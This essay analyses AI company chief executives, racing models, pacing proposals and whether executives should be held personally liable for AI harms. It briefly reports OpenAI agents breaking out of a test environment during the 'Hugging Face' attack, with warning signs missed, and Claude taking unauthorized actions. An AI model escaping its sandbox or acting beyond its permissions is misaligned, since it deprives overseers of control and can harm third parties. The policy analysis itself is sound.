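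Amodei has led research at two of these companies. The journalist Karen Hao describes in *Empire of AI* (2025) how, as a research leader at OpenAI, he argued for making language models bigger as fast as possible while holding back their release, so that the company would have time to make them safe. Anthropic did something very similar in 2026 with its Mythos models. The similarity suggests that Amodei personally influenced both companies, but the evidence is not clear-cut. Hao also reports that Altman and Sutskever backed the plan at OpenAI, and several colleagues from that period went with Amodei to Anthropic.

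### Two lists of nine

In October 2026 Amodei gave his account of Anthropic's record in a public argument with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. The argument began when someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Calvin listed nine things he thought were hard to reconcile with a company devoted to safety. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

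Amodei said that four of Calvin's examples, such as computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, were ordinary business and came before his call to slow frontier AI development. He defended two changes to Anthropic's safety policies as necessary. He agreed that the company could have handled the other three examples better and took responsibility for them. These were the letter to Congress, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the bill itself.

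Amodei's list includes supporting California's AI safety law, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and the dispute with the Pentagon. The item that set Anthropic back the most may be the delayed release of its Mythos models. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had the first of these models in February but did not release one generally until June, when its protections against hacking were stronger. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

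A company's sacrifice doesn't show that another chief executive would have decided differently. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version, in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. A bolder chief executive who had released Mythos in February might have received the same order four months earlier. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

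Amodei also wrote that many of the things Calvin criticised follow from the "race to the top", a strategy he thinks works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier. If so, that strategy produced much of both lists. The computing deals and fast research keep the company at the frontier, and the delays and restrictions are meant to set an example there. Anyone who credits the founders with the second list should then hold them responsible for much of the first, because they chose the strategy.

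The leaked bill is a rare case in which the positions of a chief executive and his company visibly differed. Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing frontier AI development, but the draft law that Anthropic circulated didn't contain those ideas. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, gave part of the reason in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said some ideas, including those in the essay, were so new that his team was still working out whether and how to turn them into legal language. Lawmakers who read only the essay would have overestimated what Anthropic was asking them to do.

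## How much can one chief executive change while rivals carry on?

In defending Anthropic's record, Amodei assumes that a company at the front of the race can get its rivals to raise their safety standards to match its own. A more pessimistic view is that pressure from rivals makes the leader lower its standards to match theirs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known mathematical version of that view.

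### A model of the race

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only one can win. Five quantities describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ is the weight of skill. When µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, and a team gains little by cutting corners.
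- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

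Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. It depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety at equilibrium (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ ÷ (e × n) |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1)) |
| Every team's capability | Lead over the second team ÷ e |

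Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1 ÷ n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n).

In this example, µ is 1, e is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the safety level that the strongest possible team (c = 1) would choose, and the chance of a disaster averaged over all the capabilities the winner might have.

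| Teams | Safety chosen by the strongest possible team | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 83% |

The strongest team gives up a third of its safety when it has one rival and two thirds when it has four. Halving the hostility between teams would have the same effect on its choice as halving the number of rivals, because the model multiplies the two. If the model is right, hostility between chief executives, such as Musk and Altman, is itself a safety problem.

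Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same µ and e, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

### What if the leader refuses to race?

The replacement test gives a personal share of zero in this model, because anyone with the same enmity in the same position would choose the same level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader who chooses differently, but their payoffs are enough to calculate what would happen.

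Suppose everyone knows every capability, e is 0.5, and the leader is 0.1 ahead of its only rival. At equilibrium the leader's safety is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader publicly binds itself to complete safety, the rival can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower. The leader then loses, and the chance of disaster falls to about 10%.

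If there is a third team 0.1 behind the second, the same sacrifice leaves the chance of disaster at 80%, because the other two teams race each other and the second team's lead of 0.1 again gives a safety level of 0.2. So one chief executive can change a great deal with a single rival but very little when two rivals are close together.

Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge some of their model's simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity and having teams jump straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other step by step. The model also leaves out governments, customers and employees, and the possibility that teams imitate a careful rival. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, but carelessness can too, as when OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack.

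Newer work fills some of these gaps. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude that a race between the United States and China is a trust dilemma. Both sides would rather hold back together than race, but each fears that the other won't hold back. Weber's effort game has the same structure. Unlike *Racing to the Precipice*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 model forecasts dates, but it takes a company's policy as given and doesn't work out how rivals would respond.

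### Six weeks in November

Amodei's announcement of 30 November 2026 is the closest thing to a live test. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The extra weeks were mainly for improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary.

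One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it.

A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Amodei's refusal to stop completely while others carry on. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but the head of every company can make the same argument for their own company, and they can't all be right.

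Anthropic had slowed down before without announcing it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had in fact paused some of its training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Rivals can't imitate a pause they don't know about, so Amodei's decision to publicise the November delay may matter more than the delay itself.

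### Why six weeks became three days

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is short because researchers can keep improving algorithms and the later stages of training, with help from existing models.

The same forecasters think Anthropic's 14-day wait would do more, although it sounds shorter. Lifland reports that if it lasted throughout takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Unlike a delay to one training run, the wait applies to each new model, so the lost time accumulates.

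In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shortest that Amodei proposes for the whole industry. The resulting 126-day delay would fall well short of the extra year or two he hopes pacing could provide, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

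These figures leave out any effect on other companies and governments. If the November delay made an industry-wide 60-day wait two percentage points more likely, the indirect effect would be 2% of 126 days, or 2.5 days, which is as large as the direct effect. Nobody knows whether the true increase is zero, two points or twenty, so the estimate of two to three days applies only if nobody else reacts.

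Waiting could also make things worse. Anthropic's rivals would catch up, and in the race model the leader takes fewer safety precautions when its lead is smaller.

The estimate also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the world could be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive when they otherwise would have.

A company that delays while its rivals carry on can postpone the date when anyone reaches a given capability by no more than its lead over the next company. If it is three months ahead and waits for two, the date can move by up to two months. If it waits for six, the date can move by no more than three, because the next company gets there first. The gaps between American companies are small, so Amodei could postpone the date by a few months at most.

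### The race to the top

Amodei thinks the indirect effects are the main point. Besides the pressure from recruits and customers, he names two ways a careful company can change its rivals. They can adopt its published safety techniques, and the public can supervise the whole industry better when one company publishes detailed analyses of the risks. He thinks a company that isn't in the lead can still have these effects to some extent.

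His recruiting stories are hard for outsiders to check, but a public example came in September. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for any other company. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

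Altman, a rival's chief executive, agreed within days to copy a specific practice, which is good evidence for the theory. But he had only promised to do it, and he had other reasons to look cooperative, because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that same week with a warning about both companies.

Customers can reward weaker safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and Constantin reports that Amodei admitted rivals sometimes use this to win customers. Unlike evaluators with laptops, those safeguards are a daily nuisance to some paying users. Rivals may copy the practices that cost them little and win customers by leaving out the ones that annoy them.

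Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade because he believes even the best company's practices are far from adequate. He also doubts some of the recruiting evidence, because candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

### Clauses that follow the least careful company

Some safety policies let a company lower its standards because of what a rival does. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

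Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because it would then add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

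A sensible argument for these clauses is that a company that promises to be careful whatever happens gives its rivals no reason to be careful, and might lose its place to someone worse. But every company can claim that it adds little to the risk, just as each can claim that it barely affects the industry's pace.

The clauses also give careless chief executives more influence than careful ones. Musk could trigger a written exception in another company's policy by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, but no clause obliges him to match a safeguard that Amodei adds.

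### Influence through the law

A chief executive can also try to change the rules for everybody. Amodei counts Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, among the company's nine costly decisions. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so it also binds Anthropic's largest rivals.

Amodei's share of the credit for the law is hard to separate from other people's. The state senator Scott Wiener wrote it after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed his stricter bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed the stricter bill, while Amodei had written to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei's qualified support didn't save that bill, and the one that passed with Anthropic's endorsement was much milder.

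In 2025 he also publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed that measure by 99 votes to 1, too wide a margin for one executive's opinion to have decided the result. His support might matter more in a close vote on the federal bills that lawmakers were drafting in late 2026.

### Could they simply agree?

If acting alone achieves so little, the people in charge could instead slow down together. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked Altman on 11 September why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. Altman answered, "I think that will happen," and added that nobody should let egos or profit get in the way.

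The question is reasonable because only a few companies lead the field, and Amodei, Altman and Musk all said publicly in the same month that development needed to slow down. Altman accepted that slowing down would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Their employees had already asked for something similar. On 28 July, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, noted that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta but, at that point, no chief executive. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.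 Any replacement for Altman or Amodei would face the same staff, so the petition is a reason to expect some slowing down whoever is in charge.

Competition law is one obstacle to an agreement, because American courts may treat a deal between rivals to hold back their products as an illegal restraint of trade, even if the motive is safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman had wanted the government, rather than any one company, to make decisions about slowing down, but he now said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both may be right, because a company can legally slow down by itself and hope that others follow, but negotiating the dates with them is riskier.

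They would also have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a common limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to go below a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be better than nothing but worse than other proposals. Companies could game the measure, and Pachocki notes that it is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements made after pretraining.

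Shontell's imaginary room left out some people, including Zuckerberg. In Weber's effort game, a single holdout ruins the result for everybody. One holdout does less damage in the race model. If every other company kept to complete safety, the holdout would only have to stay slightly ahead of them and could be nearly as careful. But two holdouts of similar strength would race each other, and the danger would return.

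Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In October Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had those models. An agreement among American chief executives to slow down could therefore gain a year at most before somebody else caught up, unless China slowed down too. Lifland and his colleagues think that getting the risk very low would take many years, so they want an immediate pause followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he also wants talks with China, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

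The industry had signed a voluntary safety pact by early October, but the pact was President Trump's (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Altman called it "much better than nothing" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). Some campaigners still think the companies are a better target than Washington. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that AI may start to transform its own development in 2027, which leaves 6 to 12 months to act. He recommends pressing the companies to slow down or pause without waiting for the government, and would turn to Washington only after an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face hack.

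## Should the law hold AI executives personally responsible?

Punishing another chief executive for carelessness can make sense even if Amodei's delay gave the world only a few extra days. A penalty doesn't have to match a person's share of the cause, because its purpose is to change a decision. It can do that if the person controls the decision and minds the penalty.

### A penalty for one decision

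Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that criminals could use to attack hospitals. The chief executive can order an extra month of testing first. With some invented numbers:

- Without the tests, the chance of a serious attack is 10%. With them it is 9%, because most of the danger comes from things the chief executive can't change.
- An attack would do $5 billion of damage to other people.
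- The month costs the company $20 million. The chief executive personally loses $200,000 of that, through a smaller bonus and cheaper shares.

The tests are worth doing because they reduce the expected damage by $50 million (1% × $5 billion). But the chief executive loses $200,000 and gains nothing, so a selfish one will skip them.

Now suppose the law fines the chief executive $5 million if an attack happens after they skipped the tests, and regulators can prove their case half the time. Skipping the tests then has an expected cost of 10% × 50% × $5 million = $250,000. That is more than $200,000, so even a selfish chief executive orders the tests, although the decision affects only a tenth of the danger.

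The fine works because a chief executive who orders the tests doesn't have to pay it. If the law fined the chief executive after any attack, whether or not they had ordered the tests, the tests would reduce their expected fine by only (10% − 9%) × 50% × $5 million = $25,000. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to change their decision. A $5 million fine would give the same small incentive if a court required proof that the tests would have stopped the particular attack.

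Write p for the chance of harm without the precaution, p′ for the chance with it, q for the chance that a regulator wins, F for the fine and c for what the precaution costs the executive. The fine changes the decision if

- p × q × F > c, when only careless executives pay
- (p − p′) × q × F > c, when executives pay for any harm

A small causal share makes p − p′ small, so it weakens a penalty for bad results. It doesn't weaken a penalty for carelessness.

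A law can also punish an executive for skipping the tests whether or not anything goes wrong. If inspectors would catch this half the time, the same $5 million fine has an expected cost of $2.5 million. For the worst outcomes, this is probably the only kind of penalty that makes sense, because a threat to sue afterward does little good if the catastrophe is bad enough.

### Where the penalty misses

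Competition can make the precaution too expensive for a fine to matter. If a month's delay costs the company $1 billion because customers move to a rival, a founder who owns 2% of it loses $20 million. In the example, the fine would have to be more than $400 million to deter the founder. A prison sentence or a ban from running companies might still work, since money gives less protection against those. If a rival in another country releases a similar model that month, the law may change the chief executive's decision without making the hospitals any safer.

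Owners who want the release can also cancel the penalty by adding $250,000 to the chief executive's pay or buying insurance. For this reason, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids financial companies to pay their employees' regulatory fines, and forbids insurance against them. Owners can also dismiss a chief executive who delays and look for one who worries less about fines, so the penalty has to reach the owners when they are the ones making the choice.

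A penalty is useless against someone who had no authority to prevent the harm. A head of safety who can write warnings but can't stop a release is equally likely to be punished whatever they do, so fining them only discourages people from taking the job. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but prosecutors charged only two individuals over the 11 deaths, both supervisors on the rig, and dropped the manslaughter charges against them three years later.

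OpenAI's release rules create a similar risk, because Altman can designate someone else to decide whether a model is safe enough. If the law held only the person who signed off responsible, he could avoid legal responsibility by delegating the decision. A sensible rule would hold him responsible for whom he chose and how he supervised them.

### Baseball managers and the space shuttle

Punishing a person can also replace finding out what went wrong. In *Scapegoating in Baseball* (1964), the sociologists William Gamson and Norman Scotch discussed why losing teams change managers so often, and suspected that the manager made little difference to the results. A club can't sack all its players mid-season, so it sacks the manager, and this ritual reassures the fans that somebody is doing something.

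Gamson and Scotch had few cases to work with, but later evidence supports them. Jan van Ours and Martin van Tuijl (2016) studied 14 seasons of Dutch professional football and found that teams improved after dismissing a coach mid-season, but teams that kept their coach through a similar slump improved just as much.

The most detailed study of this problem in safety concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The presidential commission on the accident focused on this flawed decision, and many people concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety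 rules to keep to the schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with much the same suspicion, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. The seals had shown damage as early as 1981. Each time, engineers and managers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, until damage that should have alarmed them looked normal. Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance". New managers would have inherited the same files and habits. By 2003, under different managers, NASA had also got used to foam striking the shuttle during launch, and *Columbia* broke up after a piece hit its wing.

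Vaughan doesn't quite clear the individuals, though. If Thiokol's managers had stood by their engineers that evening, NASA would probably have postponed the launch. The history explains why they gave way, but they still had the authority to refuse.

Blame can also make people hide problems. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators gave up some punishments to get this information. AI companies know about most of their own incidents before anybody else does, so a law that punished executives for every incident would give those executives a strong reason not to look for incidents.

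### When nobody is named

The opposite danger is that responsibility spreads so thinly that nobody feels it. John Darley and Bibb Latané showed this in an experiment published in 1968. Students talked over an intercom, and one of them, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the participants who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

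When several committees in a company approve a decision, no one may be personally responsible for it. The British bank HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 after years of reckless lending, and the government had to put in billions of pounds. Regulators fined one executive, Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending, £500,000 and banned him from senior jobs in finance. They took no action against the two chief executives of that period or the chairman. A parliamentary commission said in 2013 that those three were mainly responsible. It also complained that senior bankers generally had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making".

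Cummings's case could be called scapegoating or diffusion of responsibility. He had made many of the loans, so he wasn't innocent, but the people who had set the bank's strategy could point to the board, the auditors and the committees.

### Three ways to name someone in advance

Britain holds senior managers in finance personally responsible through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most financial companies by the end of 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the company breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but must show that they didn't take the steps a reasonable person in their position would have taken. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime began.

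The case of the bank TSB shows how the law can hold an executive personally responsible. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and the move went so badly that many couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not checking properly whether the main supplier was ready. The supplier belonged to TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, so the owners had helped to create the problem, but Abarca still had the authority to demand better evidence that the supplier was ready.

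The official evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators that run it, surveyed firms for an evaluation in 2020, about 95% said it was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But these firms were answering their own supervisor, and there was no comparison group. In July 2025 the government proposed to simplify the regime with the aim of halving its administrative burden, partly by taking the certification rules for less senior staff out of legislation.

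After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to sign a certification of its financial reports. Someone who certifies a report knowing that it is false faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do it wilfully. The law's weakness is that prosecutors must prove the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy maintained that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

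Another part of the same act applies regardless of what the executive knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the government can reclaim a year of the chief executive's bonuses and profits from selling company shares. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, a former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although nobody had accused him of taking part in the company's fraud.

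Studies of certification give mixed results. In the summer of 2002 American regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their latest accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that investors neither rewarded the companies whose heads swore nor punished the others. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied only banks, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to judge, and found that their share prices rose slightly after certification.

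Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting choices to make their profits look better until 2002, and did so much less afterwards. But companies then made more use of real business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research to meet a profit target. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many things besides certification, and the scandals themselves had frightened executives, so the act's effect is hard to isolate. A similar shift could happen in AI. An executive who must certify that staff completed certain tests may make sure those tests are done and neglect safety work that the certification doesn't cover.

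The toughest rule of the three comes from American food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich was the president of a small company in Buffalo that repackaged medicines. A jury convicted him because the company had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, though nobody proved he knew about it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 by five votes to four.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the same rule to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in one of its warehouses, written to Park, and then found rats there again. Park, who was fined $250, said he had given the job of dealing with the problem to people he trusted. The Court held that prosecutors only had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An executive who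 was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

Later penalties have been much heavier. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg business, each received three months in prison after its eggs infected nearly 2,000 confirmed victims with salmonella in 2010. Prosecutors didn't allege that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. Freese is right that nobody relies on a chief executive's feelings about salmonella, but American law gives chief executives a reason to care about it.

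| Regime | What the authorities must show | Does ignorance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers (UK) | The company broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager didn't take reasonable steps | Only if a reasonable manager wouldn't have known |
| Certification (US) | The executive signed a false report knowing that it was false | Yes |
| Responsible corporate officer (US) | The executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and didn't | No |

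Such prosecutions are too rare for anyone to measure their effect on food poisoning. They may become rarer, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid criminal cases over regulatory breaches when the accused didn't know they were doing wrong.

The best evidence that personal liability makes executives careful comes from nineteenth-century New England, where a bank's managers could lose their own property if it failed. States then passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law changed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks whose managers married before and after the change. Banks run by men who married after it borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich.

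A wedding date has little to do with a banker's skill, so the comparison is fairly convincing. But it concerns small banks whose managers could lose much of what they owned. A founder whose AI company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars may not notice a fine of the size British regulators usually impose.

Britain has also extended a narrow form of personal responsibility to managers at technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require an online service to name a senior manager when it requests information, and that manager can be prosecuted if the company doesn't comply. This avoids most of the problems with authority and cause, because a named manager can nearly always make sure the company answers the request.

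### Who is being sued over AI?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had talked to ChatGPT for months, increasingly about his distress. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman brought forward the 2024 release of the GPT-4o model to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

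The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* names Altman as a defendant alongside three OpenAI companies. The family is also suing ten unnamed employees, who allegedly helped override the safety process, and ten unnamed investors, who allegedly pressed for an early release. If a jury believed all of it, Altman's share of the blame under the replacement test would shrink, because the same investors would have pressed any chief executive. He could still be liable, since the Raines allege that he personally ordered the release to be sped up. If the investors did force the early release, it makes sense to sue them too.

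Other bereaved families have sued Altman. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died, names him as a defendant in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue both OpenAI and Altman. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went ahead and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Most of the counts concerning deception, negligence and defective design are against all the defendants, but the state accuses only the company of fraud.

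These allegations are about authority and particular decisions, which is what a court needs. According to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, Florida's consumer law applies to corporate officers who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them. Yet Florida's lawyers also quote a *New Yorker* profile in which a board member calls Altman "unconstrained by truth". The state could win without this explanation by character, and it could prove that Altman is dishonest and still lose if it couldn't show what he decided about ChatGPT.

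It is hard to judge how well the fines would deter executives. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which would be trivial for the head of such a company if the court found one violation, but could reach $10 billion if it counted a million users separately. Court orders may matter more. In September, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state asked a court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails from a third party. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reports that the state's earlier investigation had widened to include possible criminal charges.

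Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of advertising safety it didn't deliver, and Iowa adds a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these as suits against OpenAI, but Florida's suit is often described that way too, so this doesn't settle whether any of the eight names Altman as a defendant.

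Texas named Sam Altman in its own lawsuit against OpenAI nine days later. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, called this unusual. Whole sentences of the Texas complaint match Florida's, including one that attributes OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit", so the two states didn't reach their view of Altman independently. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close race for the Senate at the time, and a famous defendant attracts more attention than a company. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants safety standards that apply to the whole industry.

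Two other states investigated the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, but they treated Altman differently. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names him in its headline, but the subpoena it announces demands answers from the company. In November California sued OpenAI's foundation and its main business. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't name Altman, though it allows for up to 100 defendants whom the state may identify later.

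California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had got out of the test environment. If someone with the authority to stop the tests saw the signs and carried on, it is fair to hold that person personally responsible. If nobody recognised the signs as warnings, the case looks more like *Challenger*, and punishing one executive would probably do less good than changing how the company monitors its tests.

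Federal investigators have also started to question individuals. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had already demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. People at other AI companies had received such demands too, but the commission didn't name them. A demand for testimony isn't an accusation, but it could be more useful than another lawsuit naming Altman. Outsiders can rarely tell who inside an AI company knew about a danger and who could have stopped the work, and witnesses under oath have to answer both questions.

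## Which safeguards hold whoever is in charge?

Fines and sworn testimony influence the current chief executive, but Freese wants safeguards that outlast that person. A simple way to check for them is to imagine a careless chief executive taking over an AI company tomorrow. This person wants to release models quickly and would drop any promise that got in the way, but wouldn't openly break the law. The questions for each safeguard are who could waive it, how fast, and who would know.

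This successor test also helps assign credit and blame. If the chief executive could drop a safeguard within a week without anyone outside noticing, the company's safety depends on that person, and it is reasonable to praise or blame them for it.

| Safeguard | Who could waive it? | How fast? | Who would know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety policy | The chief executive, usually with the board | Days or weeks | Everyone if the text changes; only staff if the company just stops following it |
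| Board safety committee | The directors who appoint it | One board meeting | The directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Probably the founders and employees, voting together | Weeks or months | Shareholders and the public |
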